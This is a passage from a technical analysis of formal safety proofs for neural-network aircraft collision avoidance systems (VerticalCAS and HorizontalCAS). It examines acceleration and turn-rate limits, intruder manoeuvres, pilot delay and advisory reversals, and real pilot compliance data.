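| 7.2 ft/s² | δ = 5 | 5.7 seconds |
| 6.2 ft/s² | δ = 6 | 6.0 seconds |

Once both are climbing at 25 ft/s, an aircraft that accelerated at 7.2 ft/s² is only 18 ft lower than one that accelerated at 12.2 ft/s². For a strengthened climb to 2,500 ft/min, the difference is 39 ft. Yet the minimum separation falls by 289 ft between δ = 0 and δ = 5. From δ = 5 to δ = 6, the ordinary climb loses another 7 ft, while the minimum separation falls by another 89 ft. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute the lost separation to pilots who respond more sluggishly, but a sluggish climb from level flight explains only a small part of it.

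The wider limits under COC could account for much more. Suppose the ownship accelerates downwards at the COC limit for three seconds before it gets the same climb advisory. With δ = 0, it is descending at 9 ft/s when the advisory arrives and takes 5.9 seconds to climb 100 ft above that point. With δ = 5, it is descending at 24 ft/s, has less acceleration available to stop the descent, and takes 10.7 seconds. The delay is almost five seconds instead of 0.7, equivalent to 119 ft of height. The network can avoid some of this loss because it takes the ownship's vertical rate as an input and may alert earlier or advise a descent instead.

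Sharp responses can also reduce separation if the network reverses its advisory. The analysis allows a different acceleration every second, so it covers a pilot who responds sharply to a mistaken advisory and slowly to its correction. With δ = 5, following a "descend" advisory for one second can leave an initially level ownship descending at 17.2 ft/s, and accelerating upward at 7.2 ft/s² then takes 2.4 seconds to stop the descent. With δ = 0, stopping it takes one second.

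### What the failure at δ = 6 means

At δ = 6, the computed set contains a cell in which the aircraft are only 12 ft apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that this cell may result from the extra states in the over-approximation, so it doesn't prove that an aircraft could get there.

Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier VerticalCAS analysis gives another reason not to treat a failed proof as a real danger. It assumed accelerations of up to g/8 under COC and between g/4 and g/3 for ordinary advisories, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 ft/s². When they let the pilot accelerate at up to g/2, or 16.1 ft/s², the proof failed. The later analysis's proof succeeds with accelerations of up to 16.2 ft/s² at δ = 4. The improvement could come from smaller cells, which would mean that the earlier failure was a false alarm. But the networks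 also changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

To show that δ = 6 is dangerous, someone would have to find a starting state and a sequence of accelerations within the limits that lead to an NMAC when the network gives the advisories. The published experiment doesn't include such a search. We also can't tell from it which limit matters most, because δ widens the limits for COC and for the other advisories together. Varying them separately would take little computation, since the lists of advisories for each cell don't depend on the limits.

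### The standard pilot and real pilots

Under the collision avoidance manual from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, a pilot should begin to respond within five seconds of a first advisory and accelerate at 0.25 g (8.04 ft/s²) until the aircraft reaches the required vertical rate. For a reversal or an increase in rate, the pilot should begin to respond within 2.5 seconds and accelerate at 0.35 g (11.3 ft/s²). *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), a guide from IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, includes the manual's figures.

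The limits for strengthened advisories include the standard pilot's acceleration for reversals and increases, 11.3 ft/s², from δ = 3 upwards. But the limits for an ordinary climb include the standard acceleration for a first advisory, 8.04 ft/s², only if δ is at least 4.16. Of the values that Julian and Kochenderfer tried successfully, only δ = 5 is large enough, and the proof for that value has a margin of one foot.

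At δ = 4, the slowest climb accelerates at 8.2 ft/s², and by the simplified calculation the standard pilot would end up less than a foot below an aircraft climbing that way. A proof at δ = 4.2 would most likely succeed, unless the separation happens to jump near that value. The earlier analysis also supports this, since its slowest ordinary climb accelerates at exactly g/4, although it follows encounters only until τ = 0 and assumes gentler flying under COC. None of these δ results includes the standard pilot's five-second delay, because the pilot in the model responds at once.

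Many real pilots respond more weakly than the standard pilot model. EUROCONTROL examined 1,176 advisories that lasted more than eight seconds, drawn from a year of surveillance recordings in core European airspace. By the more lenient of two methods, 55% of pilots were following the advisory correctly after eight seconds. Another 31% were responding weakly, changing their vertical rate in the right direction but by too little. The remaining 14% had barely responded, gone the wrong way or overshot. By the stricter method, 38% were complying.

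For a level aircraft whose pilot has to climb at 1,500 ft/min, a response that the lenient method counts as weak falls outside the limits in the proof. The standard pilot waits five seconds and, three seconds later, is climbing at about 1,450 ft/min. The method tolerates a shortfall of 300 ft/min, so a response is weak if the aircraft is climbing at less than about 1,150 ft/min at that point. A pilot who also started after five seconds but responded weakly has averaged at most 6.4 ft/s², which is below the minimum of 7.2 ft/s² that δ = 5 permits. A pilot who started later might have accelerated normally, but the delay is longer than the proof allows.

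These figures are about TCAS II, and IATA and EUROCONTROL caution that the study couldn't show directly whether weak responses reduced safety. Still, the figures suggest that the lower limit on acceleration is a serious restriction for human pilots. The upper limit seems less of a problem, since 17.2 ft/s² is more than half of *g* and over twice the standard acceleration. Automation would make the limits more realistic. Some Airbus aircraft can fly TCAS advisories on autopilot, which could keep the acceleration within a narrow range, and the same should be possible for drones.

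### Holding the advised rate

In the VerticalCAS model, a pilot accelerates until the aircraft complies with the advisory and then holds the vertical rate steady. An aircraft that already complies when the advisory arrives keeps its current rate. Julian and Kochenderfer mention no tolerance for either case, so δ seems to cover how quickly pilots reach the target but not how well they hold it.

This matters because an advisory usually permits a range of vertical rates. Suppose the ownship is descending at 1,000 ft/min below an intruder and gets "do not climb". In the model, it keeps descending at 1,000 ft/min and gains 167 ft of separation in ten seconds. A real pilot could level off and still obey the advisory, and the ownship would gain almost no separation. The network might then issue "descend", but the proof doesn't cover this case.

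Small errors in holding the rate can also add up. A pilot who settles at 1,200 ft/min after an instruction to climb at 1,500 is within the 300 ft/min that IATA and EUROCONTROL accept as following the advisory. After 20 seconds, the aircraft is 100 ft lower than in the model, and 100 ft is the vertical separation it needs to avoid an NMAC. This can't happen in the model because the pilot accelerates again as soon as the rate falls below the target. The analysis could allow for such errors by letting a complying aircraft accelerate slightly in either direction, but this would enlarge the reachable set.

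### An intruder that stays level

The proof assumes that the intruder's vertical rate is zero throughout the encounter, whereas the optimisation behind the table allowed the intruder to climb or descend at up to 6,000 ft/min and accelerate at up to g/8. Julian and Kochenderfer left climbing or descending intruders to future work.

The ownship's task is much easier if the intruder flies level. An ownship climbing at 1,500 ft/min above a level intruder gains 25 ft of separation every second. If the intruder climbs at the same rate, the ownship gains none and must climb faster or reverse. A level intruder that accelerates upwards at g/8 reaches that rate in a little over six seconds. The networks in the proof take only the relative altitude, the ownship's vertical rate and τ as inputs, so for the same three values and the same previous advisory, they give the same advisory whether the intruder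 is level or climbing.

IATA and EUROCONTROL note that an intruder sometimes manoeuvres vertically in a way that defeats the original advisory, and TCAS then strengthens or reverses it. The FAA's booklet on TCAS II lists better reversals in "vertical chase situations" among the reasons for version 7.1, the latest revision of the system's logic.

Networks can take the intruder's vertical rate as an input, as do those in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) and the more recent VerticalCAS networks of Christensen and colleagues. The computing time also looks manageable. The grid divides the ownship's vertical rate into 43 segments, and doing the same for the intruder would raise verifier time from 5.54 CPU-hours to about 240 if each query took as long as before, close to the 227 that HorizontalCAS needed. The proof itself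 is likely to be harder, because an intruder that can accelerate makes every region larger and may follow the ownship up or down.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) found that whether a network passes can depend on the assumption about the intruder's vertical motion. They used a different method to test eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory except COC. With a level intruder, the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, but the other six could give advisories that lead to an avoidable NMAC. When the intruder could climb or descend, those two networks could also give unsafe advisories.

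Their results don't contradict the proofs up to δ = 5. They tested larger networks, with six layers of 45 units, and left COC advisories out of their analysis. They also considered every state from which a collision is still avoidable, down to six seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, whether or not the network's advisories would have allowed an encounter to reach that state.

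## Bounded turn rates and the intruder's freedom to manoeuvre

In HorizontalCAS, δ is both the maximum amount, in degrees per second, by which the ownship's turn rate may differ from the expected value and the fastest rate at which the intruder may turn. Julian and Kochenderfer proved their original networks safe only for δ = 0, when the intruder flies straight. They trained a second set of networks that alert more often and proved those safe for δ = 0.2. That is about 6% of the expected rate in a strong turn, whereas VerticalCAS tolerated accelerations about 40% away from the expected value.

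### Why turns are harder to bound

An aircraft that flies at speed *v* and turns at a constant *u* radians per second covers these distances in one second:

ahead: v · sin(u)/u

to the side: v · (1 − cos u)/u

The intruder's movement also depends on its relative heading ψ, so the formulas for its next position multiply sines and cosines of ψ by sines and cosines of its turn rate. If the network takes range and bearing as inputs, the analysis then has to convert that position back to range and bearing. A box in range and bearing fits this motion poorly because an intruder that passes 500 ft to the side at 385 ft/s changes its bearing by almost 38° in the next second, while the same movement at 40,000 ft changes it by about half a degree.

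To retrain the networks on *x* and *y* instead, Julian and Kochenderfer kept the table of scores and converted only the training data. The corrections that they add to straight flight use two functions:

e₁(u) = (u − sin u)/u

e₂(u) = (1 − cos u)/u

Both are zero in straight flight. Before the rotation into the ownship's new frame, the intruder's next position is:

x′ = x + v_int cos ψ − v_own + v_own e₁(u_own) − v_int sin ψ e₂(u_int) − v_int cos ψ e₁(u_int)

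y′ = y + v_int sin ψ − v_own e₂(u_own) + v_int cos ψ e₂(u_int) − v_int sin ψ e₁(u_int)

(The paper has a minus sign before v_own e₁(u_own). This must be a misprint, and it would change the position by at most a quarter of a foot.) With δ = 0, the intruder's corrections are zero and the ownship's are constant for each advisory. The position is still slightly uncertain because each cell covers one degree of relative heading, which at 185 ft/s can change the sideways movement by up to 3.2 ft per second.

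The rotation causes more trouble. When the ownship turns 3.5° to the left, an intruder 10,000 ft ahead appears to swing about 610 ft to the right, though the ownship itself has moved only 6 ft sideways. If the turn rate is uncertain by 0.2° per second either way, the intruder's apparent position is uncertain by about 70 ft. Its relative heading is also uncertain, and the two errors are linked because both come from the same turn. The box does not preserve this link, so it can pair the position from the fastest turn with the heading from the slowest. That combination can make an intruder that will miss appear to be on a collision course.

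Adler and Jeannin, in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs*, derived formulas for where an obstacle is safe while the ownship turns through a fixed angle and then flies straight. At 200 ft/s and 3° per second, the ownship follows a circle with a radius of about 3,820 ft. With a 500 ft buffer, an obstacle beside the turn is safe if it is less than 3,320 ft or more than 4,320 ft from the circle's centre. The formulas apply only to a stationary intruder, although earlier proofs of the same kind for climbs and descents covered a moving one. They also require the angle at which the turn ends, but a system like ACAS Xu gives only a turn rate.

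### The limits in the proof

As with VerticalCAS, the proof uses narrower limits than the optimisation behind the table. All values are in degrees per second and apply equally to left and right turns:

| | Limits used to build the table | Limits used in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship, COC | up to 1.5 either way | 0 ± δ |
| Ownship, weak turn | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.5 ± δ |
| Ownship, strong turn | 2.0 to 4.0 | 3.5 ± δ |
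| Intruder | up to 1.0 either way | 0 ± δ |

Covering all the original ranges would require δ = 1.5, more than seven times the largest value in a successful proof. The expected strong turn is also sharper than the original range's average of 3° per second. Adler and Jeannin use 3° per second as the rate for a hard turn, but an aircraft turning at that rate falls outside the proof even with δ = 0.2, which requires at least 3.3° per second.

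These limits are tight when expressed as bank angles. In a level, balanced turn at 200 ft/s, a rate of 3.5° per second takes a bank of about 21°. With δ = 0.2, the ownship must hold its bank between 19.7° and 21.9° in a strong turn and keep its wings within about 1.2° of level under COC. It must also reach each new turn rate instantly, although reversing a strong turn means rolling through more than 40°. A drone's autopilot might come close to this in smooth air. The intruder must also stay within about 1.2° of level, which the ownship cannot control.

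### Why a slight increase breaks the first proof

As τ counts down in the HorizontalCAS calculation, the advisories clear an area around the ownship. By τ = 0, the cleared area contains the whole NMAC region, and it continues to do so through the 115 seconds until the reachable set stops changing. With δ = 0, the proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 ft, more than twice the required 500 ft.

Raising δ slightly makes a near mid-air collision (NMAC) reachable in the computed set, but Julian and Kochenderfer don't say how far they raised it. It seems surprising that a slight increase could remove the spare 546 ft, since the vertical separation shrank over several steps of δ.

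Part of the reason may be the one-degree heading cells. With δ = 0 and the advisory COC, the relative heading stays the same, so an encounter in the cell from 10° to 11° remains there. With δ = 0.01, each aircraft may turn by 0.01° in a second, so the relative heading may change by 0.02°. The region then runs from 9.98° to 11.02° and touches the cells on both sides, and the next step treats all three cells as entirely reachable. The relative heading in the computed set can therefore change by a full degree every second, fifty times the actual maximum rate. If this is what happens, any increase in δ causes a sudden loss of precision, and smaller heading cells would recover some of it.

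Slow turns also have a real effect, since an intruder that turns at 0.1° per second for a minute ends up about 580 ft to the side of its original path. The ownship wouldn't lose all of that separation, because the network receives the intruder's new position every second and can respond. The published results don't show how much of the failure comes from the intruder's real movement and how much from the cells.

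### Proving more by alerting more

Julian and Kochenderfer name two remedies, smaller cells and a more robust network, and tried the second. They lowered the penalty for alerting, computed a new table and trained new networks on it. With a lower penalty, the system issues an advisory instead of COC in more states, so it starts to turn the ownship while the intruder is further away.

The benefit of an earlier turn is large because sideways displacement grows roughly with the square of the time. For an ownship at 200 ft/s:

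| Time spent turning | Displacement in a weak turn | Displacement in a strong turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 65 ft | 150 ft |
| 10 seconds | 260 ft | 590 ft |
| 15 seconds | 580 ft | 1,280 ft |
| 20 seconds | 1,020 ft | 2,150 ft |

Alerting five seconds earlier can thus more than double the separation a strong turn creates. It also shortens the time under COC, when the heading cells probably degrade the analysis most.

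The new networks avoid NMACs for δ = 0.2, but they alert more often, and Julian and Kochenderfer don't report how much more often. The alert rate matters for judging the result because nuisance alerts are one of the complaints about TCAS, and a system that turned the ownship away from every distant aircraft might be easy to prove safe but useless in practice. The retraining also changed the table, so the second proof shows only that a more cautious policy tolerates δ = 0.2, not that the original one does.

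### The 15 ft/s advantage

All these proofs fix the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s, or about 118 and 110 knots. HorizontalCAS is meant to extend to ranges of speeds, but each aircraft's speed would add a dimension to the grid. Dividing each speed range into only ten cells would multiply the number of cells and the verifier time by a hundred. Julian (2020) acknowledges in his thesis, *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks*, that the method doesn't scale well with the number of state variables.

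The choice of speeds also helps the proof. When Julian and Kochenderfer gave both aircraft the same speed in initial studies, they couldn't verify safety. They attribute this to over-approximation, which let the intruder move closer in the computed set than it really could.

For example, suppose the intruder follows directly behind the ownship on the same heading, and the cells are 50 ft wide. If the ownship is 15 ft/s faster, the whole region of possible intruder positions falls back 15 ft each second, so a calculation error of less than 15 ft can't push it into a nearer cell. At equal speeds the region doesn't fall back, so any error towards the ownship extends it into the next cell, and the following step treats that whole cell as reachable. Drawing a new box around a 50 ft square after a 3.5° rotation adds about 3 ft to its width, which is enough to cause such an error. If this happens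 every second, the calculated separation falls from 1,000 ft to zero in 20 seconds, although the real distance hasn't changed.

Smaller cells would slow this false approach but not stop it. It might be better to track the relationship between position and heading, as the extra constraint in VerticalCAS does for altitude and vertical rate.

### What an equal or faster intruder can really do

Julian and Kochenderfer also give a more general reason for the failure. They write that the method can't guarantee safety when the intruder has at least as much control authority (speed and ability to turn) as the ownship, because the intruder could chase the ownship into an NMAC. This limit would come from how the aircraft can move, so refining the cells could not remove it.

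The theory of pursuit games supports the claim for faster intruders. In these games a pursuer tries to catch an evader, and both fly as well as their limits allow. *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion Game*, by Exarchos and Tsiotras, cites an established result that a pursuer is certain to catch the evader from any starting position only if it is faster and not at a major disadvantage in manoeuvrability. Against such an intruder, no set of advisories could pass a reachability test that covers unlimited time and every permitted turn. This limit is likely to be most awkward for small drones, because most aircraft they could meet are faster. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, by Irfan, Julian and colleagues, deals with drones of this kind.

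The claim is too strong for an intruder with equal authority. Exarchos and Tsiotras prove that an evader at least as fast as the pursuer can escape by flying straight, provided it isn't heading even partly towards the pursuer. This holds even if the pursuer can change direction instantly. However, they define capture as the distance reaching zero, whereas an NMAC only requires the aircraft to come within 500 ft of each other.

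The difference matters when the intruder starts directly to one side. If the ownship flies straight at 200 ft/s and the intruder can turn instantly but flies at 185 ft/s, the intruder can get no closer than 38% of the original distance. A starting distance of about 1,320 ft is then enough to prevent an NMAC. At equal speeds, the intruder can get arbitrarily close given enough time, so the ownship has to turn away. Once the ownship is flying directly away, the intruder can't gain on it.

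*Games of Two Identical Vehicles* (Mitchell, 2001) gives formulas for the boundary between capture and escape when both aircraft have the same speed and the same maximum turn rate. For any relative heading, the positions from which the pursuer can force a capture form a bounded region. With a speed of 200 ft/s, turns of up to 3.5° per second and a capture distance of 500 ft, the boundary for a head-on approach is at about 7,800 ft, or 20 seconds before the two would meet. An identical intruder can force an NMAC from closer than that whatever the ownship does, but an ownship that always makes the best turn can escape if the encounter starts further away.

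HorizontalCAS begins to respond at a range of 50,000 ft, so a system that is safe against an equally capable intruder isn't ruled out in principle. It is unclear whether these networks could achieve this, since their training assumed an intruder that turns at random by at most 1° per second. The failure at equal speeds doesn't settle the question, because if those studies used δ = 0, the intruder couldn't turn to pursue the other aircraft.

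Most real intruders aren't pursuing other aircraft, but a reachability analysis has to cover pursuit unless narrow limits on the intruder's turn rate rule it out. Later work instead explicitly treats the proof as a game against the intruder.

### How late the network can start

The main proof assumes that the network starts responding to an intruder at the edge of the sensing range. When several aircraft are nearby, the ownship may have to let one come closer while it avoids another. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore asked how close an intruder could be at the start of the analysis without making an NMAC reachable.

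They removed from the first reachable set all the intruder positions inside a circle, and kept those that satisfy

(x − vt)² + y² > (vt + d)²

where *v* is the ownship's speed, *t* a chosen time and *d* a distance, which they set to 2,000 ft. The circle is centred on the point that the ownship would reach after *t* seconds of straight flight. Its radius is the distance that an equally fast intruder could cover in that time, plus 2,000 ft. An intruder outside the circle therefore can't come within 2,000 ft during the next *t* seconds if the ownship flies straight.

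| | t = 20 seconds | t = 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded distance directly ahead | 10,000 ft | 11,600 ft |
| Excluded distance directly to the side | 4,470 ft | 4,820 ft |
| Excluded distance directly behind | 2,000 ft | 2,000 ft |
| Proof | fails | succeeds |

The extra four seconds made the difference. An intruder that starts between the two circles might still be avoidable, since the failure at 20 seconds could come from over-approximation. The circle is also the same for every relative heading, so it excludes an intruder 5,000 ft ahead whether it is approaching or flying away. Separate regions for each heading, like those in Mitchell's game, would probably allow many later starts.

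The result suggests when two intruders can be dealt with one after the other. If the first is no longer a threat and the second is still outside the 24-second circle, the proof for a single intruder applies from then on. A second intruder approaching head-on from 50,000 ft takes about 100 seconds to reach the circle, which is probably often long enough to resolve the first encounter. The experiment gives no guarantee if the second intruder is already inside the circle or if both need avoiding at once. It also assumes the same speeds as the main proof.

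The experiment also shows that a proof needn't examine every part of the grid equally closely. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest using larger cells where the network's choice can't affect safety. Genin, Papusha and colleagues apply a similar idea to a simplified two-dimensional problem in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. The abstract of their talk, *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller*, describes an algorithm that finds the critical states, where the choice of action determines future safety. Exhaustively checking the network on those states is then enough to guarantee safety for a large part of the state space.

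## Pilot delay

The VerticalCAS results for different values of δ all assume that the pilot responds immediately to each advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer also tested the system with pilot delays of up to three seconds. The proof failed because a late response can cause the network to reverse its advisory repeatedly. The proof succeeded after they added a rule that allows only one reversal.

### A pilot who is up to three seconds behind

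Julian and Kochenderfer represent pilot delay by its maximum, ε seconds. During each second, the pilot may follow any advisory that the system issued in the last ε seconds. They describe a pilot who keeps climbing for ε seconds after a "descend" advisory, so with ε = 3 the pilot can follow the newest advisory or any of the three before it. The pilot chooses again every second and may return to an older advisory after following a newer one. The model assigns no probabilities to these choices, so a proof has to hold for every sequence of them.

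The analysis therefore stores with each reachable cell the advisories the pilot could still be following, in the order the system issued them. Suppose an encounter reaches a cell after COC, COC and "descend", and the network now advises "descend" again. The pilot may fly freely within the COC limits or descend. The analysis computes the region for each choice, adds every cell that either region touches, and updates the history to COC, "descend", "descend". The order matters because the oldest advisory drops out at the next step. Without histories, the analysis would have to assume the pilot could follow any of the nine advisories from any cell. The pilot could then always turn towards the intruder, so no proof could succeed.

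Encounters can reach the same cell with different histories, and the analysis has to treat each combination separately. With nine advisories, there are up to 9^ε histories. The VerticalCAS grid has 16,340 cells for each value of τ:

| Maximum delay | Possible histories | Combinations of cell and history for each τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9 | 147,060 |
| 2 seconds | 81 | 1.3 million |
| 3 seconds | 729 | 11.9 million |
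| 5 seconds | 59,049 | 965 million |

A one-second delay needs no more storage than no delay, because the choice of network already depends on the previous advisory. The larger figures are upper limits, since many histories, such as a climb, a descent and another climb in three seconds, may rarely or never occur. Delay also doesn't increase the computation needed for verification, because the list of advisories for each cell stays the same.

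### How a late pilot causes repeated reversals

With ε = 3 and δ = 0, Julian and Kochenderfer found many reachable NMAC states at τ = 0. They attribute these to a cycle in which the network keeps reversing its advisory while the pilot is still following earlier ones.

A simplified calculation shows how the cycle works. Suppose the intruder flies level, the pilot is always exactly three seconds late, and every response has an acceleration of 12.2 ft/s². When the ownship is above or below the intruder, the network advises it to move further away. When the two are at the same altitude, the network advises the ownship to continue in the direction in which it is already moving. The table begins just after the network has changed from "climb" to "descend":

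| Second | Ownship's position | Ownship's vertical rate | Network's advisory | Advisory the pilot follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | level with the intruder | 18.3 ft/s down | descend | climb, from three seconds ago |
| 1 | 12 ft below | 6.1 ft/s down | descend | climb |
| 2 | 12 ft below | 6.1 ft/s up | descend | climb |
| 3 | level with the intruder | 18.3 ft/s up | climb | descend, from second 0 |
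| 4 | 12 ft above | 6.1 ft/s up | climb | descend |
| 5 | 12 ft above | 6.1 ft/s down | climb | descend |
| 6 | level with the intruder | 18.3 ft/s down | descend | climb, from second 3 |

The state at second 6 is the same as at second 0, so the cycle can repeat until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The ownship never gets more than 14 ft from the intruder's altitude. Yet each advisory is sensible for the position and vertical rate at that moment, and a pilot who obeyed the first "descend" immediately would be 100 ft below the intruder after about four seconds.

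The optimisation behind the table penalises reversals, but it penalises an NMAC far more. It also doesn't allow for a pilot who is three seconds behind. Because it assumes the pilot is about to obey, each time it treats the penalty for one more reversal as small compared with the penalty for a collision.

The real networks also depend on τ and the previous advisory, so they won't follow the simple rule in the calculation exactly. Julian and Kochenderfer don't report a simulated encounter that ends in an NMAC this way, and some of the NMAC states in the computed set may come from over-approximation. But the calculation shows that the cycle is physically possible, since it needs only a constant delay and a network that changes its advisory every three seconds.

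### Allowing only one reversal

Julian and Kochenderfer's repair is an online cost, which is applied while the system runs and leaves the network unchanged. The system counts how often it has reversed the direction of its advisories. If the network's output would cause a second reversal, the system continues the previous advisory. To account for this rule, the analysis stores the number of reversals with each cell, alongside the history. With the rule in place, the reachable set at τ = 0 contained no NMAC states.

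The rule works because old advisories expire. In the example, the change to "climb" at second 3 uses up the one permitted reversal, so the system continues with "climb" at second 6, when the network would choose "descend". By then, every advisory that the pilot could be following is also "climb", so the pilot has to climb. The ownship dips 14 ft below the intruder, climbs back through the intruder's altitude at second 9 and is 100 ft above it at about second 13. This is soon enough if the cycle begins early in the encounter, but not if the aircraft lose horizontal separation at second 10. The successful proof shows that, under its assumptions, the one permitted reversal always leaves the ownship enough time.

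The published result is for τ = 0, whereas the proofs without delay continue until the set stops changing. In a long encounter, the system would presumably have to reset the count so that an old reversal doesn't restrict its response to a new threat. If it resets the count too soon, the cycle could start again. Julian and Kochenderfer don't specify when to reset it.

The proof also can't show what harm the rule might do when the intruder manoeuvres, because the intruder in the analysis always flies level. Suppose the system has already reversed from "descend" to "climb" and the ownship is climbing at 2,500 ft/min, 300 ft above the intruder. If the intruder starts to climb at 3,500 ft/min, the vertical separation falls below 100 ft after 12 seconds. The system can command a faster climb, but if the ownship has reached its limit, the only vertical escape may be a descent, which the rule forbids.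 The rule could therefore cause a collision here, even if it prevents one in another encounter.

A large penalty on a second reversal would be more flexible than a ban, because the system could still reverse again when every other advisory scored much worse. The standardised ACAS Xa already has online costs for changes of advisory. However, a penalty would be harder to verify because it changes the scores that the verifier has to compare, while a ban only replaces one advisory with another after the network has chosen.

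A single reversal can also be dangerous if the intruder's pilot is late too. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* (2025), gives an example from simulations at NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Two descending, turning aircraft both carry ACAS Xa, which tells the first to maintain its descent and the second to level off. The outcome depends on the second pilot:

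- If both pilots respond normally, the aircraft pass with 659 ft of vertical separation.
- If the second pilot ignores the advisories, the system reverses the first aircraft to a climb, and they pass with 450 ft.
- If the second pilot responds slowly, the system reverses both aircraft. The second receives "descend" just as it has begun to level off, while the first has started to climb. The encounter ends in an NMAC.

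Each aircraft receives only one reversal in the slow case, so a limit of one reversal per aircraft would not have prevented the NMAC. The example also shows that a late response can be worse than none, because the system may change its advisory just before the pilot acts on the old one.

### Late and sluggish at once

The delay test used δ = 0, so the pilot always accelerates at the nominal rate. Neither this test nor the proofs up to δ = 5 cover a pilot who responds late and also accelerates more slowly than the nominal rate.

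The two problems can add up. Suppose a level ownship follows an outdated "descend" for three seconds before its pilot obeys "climb". At nominal acceleration, it loses about 75 ft of altitude before it stops descending. With δ = 5, the pilot may accelerate downwards at 17.2 ft/s² and then upwards at only 7.2 ft/s², which increases the loss to about 100 ft.

Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier analysis is somewhat reassuring because its delay test appears to have allowed any acceleration from g/4 to g/3 after an ordinary advisory. With ε = 3, the proof again failed at first and succeeded once the system prevented a second reversal. But that analysis used different networks, so its result may not hold for the later ones.

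### Other kinds of delay

ICAO's standard pilot model assumes a fixed delay of 5 seconds for a first advisory and 2.5 seconds for later ones. The proof covers delays of up to 3 seconds, so it does not cover the response to a first advisory. The 2.5-second delay is within the limit, although the analysis lets the pilot change advisory only at whole seconds and so cannot represent that delay exactly.

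A longer first delay may be less harmful than a longer delay after a reversal. Before the first advisory, the pilot's history contains only COC, so the pilot spends the extra two seconds flying within the COC limits rather than following an instruction in the wrong direction. An analysis with separate delay limits for first and later advisories would match the standard better than a single ε of five seconds, which would also let the pilot follow five-second-old advisories after a reversal.

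Stroeve's earlier paper, *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), uses a random delay. The pilot takes a fixed 2.5 seconds to prepare for a first advisory, then a random time to act, with a mean of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Responses to later advisories take only the random time. This time follows a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit, so no value of ε covers every case. In this model, more than 99% of responses to a first advisory take longer than three seconds, as do about 27% of responses to later ones.

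| Pilot's behaviour | Does the proof with ε = 3 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Yes, up to three seconds |
| Random delay | Only if the delay can never exceed three seconds |
| No response | No, because every advisory expires after three seconds |
| Response in the wrong direction | Only if the system advised that direction within the last three seconds |

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, the ownship follows its previous advisory instead of its current one, which makes it one second late, and it accelerates in the opposite direction 20% of the time. A reachability analysis that allowed the ownship to accelerate in the opposite direction would almost certainly find an NMAC, because it does not account for how unlikely a long run of such mistakes is.

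### How pilots respond in practice

The most direct measurements of delay in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* come from flight recordings of 79 advisories at four European airlines between 2002 and 2004. The average delay was close to 5 seconds for first advisories and slightly more than 2.5 seconds for later ones, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. A three-second limit is therefore too short for the typical response to a first advisory, and it leaves little room for variation in later ones. Most pilots also accelerated less than the standard pilot. The sample is small and old, but larger datasets rely on radar, which usually records an aircraft's position only every four or five seconds, so it can't measure such delays well.

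Radar data are better evidence of whether pilots respond at all. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) used recordings from around large US airports between 2008 and 2016. It counted a pilot as complying with a climb or descend advisory if the aircraft reached at least 400 ft/min in the right direction within 15 seconds. According to Stroeve's summary of the results, pilots complied in 62% of cases, excluding approaches to parallel runways. The rate was 58% for climbs and 69% for descents.

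This definition of compliance is lenient enough to include a pilot who waits ten seconds and then climbs at a third of the advised rate, which is far outside the range of responses the VerticalCAS proof covers. The share of pilots who respond as the proof requires must therefore be lower than 62%.

European recordings show the same weakness. Eight seconds after a first advisory to climb or descend, 27% of pilots hadn't followed it or had gone the opposite way, compared with 10% for first advisories of all kinds. Pilots followed later advisories considerably more often. A survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries suggested that pilots don't follow about 11% of advisories. The most common reason, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it.

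Ignoring an advisory is not always dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories occurred while the aircraft were safely separated by 500 ft of altitude, the standard spacing between certain kinds of traffic. Pilots who know this may reasonably rely on their own visual judgment, but a proof that no encounter can end in an NMAC must also cover the encounters in which that judgment is wrong.

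Stroeve's simulations suggest that missing responses matter more than late ones. The 2023 paper used four sets of 50,000 encounters that would have ended in an NMAC without a collision avoidance system. Both aircraft carried either TCAS II or ACAS Xa, and the simulations included sensor errors. Each encounter with random pilot behaviour ran 20 times. The ranges cover both systems and all four sets:

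| Behaviour of both pilots | Encounters that still ended in an NMAC |
|---|---|
| Standard response | 0 to 0.39% |
| 10% ignore the first advisory but may respond to later ones | 0.12% to 0.95% |
| 10% ignore every advisory | 1.03% to 2.11% |

The last row can't fall much below 1%, because both pilots ignore every advisory in 1% of encounters. The second and third rows also include random delays and accelerations. When all pilots responded, but with varying timing and acceleration, the NMAC probability in encounters with turns or changes of vertical rate rose by 13% to 30% for TCAS II and by 34% to 600% for ACAS Xa. The 600% increase started from a very low risk, and ACAS Xa remained safer than TCAS II except in encounters that combined turns with vertical changes.

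Stroeve generated the encounters to cover a range of manoeuvres, not to match the mix in real airspace, so the percentages are more informative as a comparison between pilot models than as absolute risks. The comparison also matters for neural networks, because a network that copies an optimised table can inherit weaknesses from the table's assumptions about pilots.

### Remote pilots

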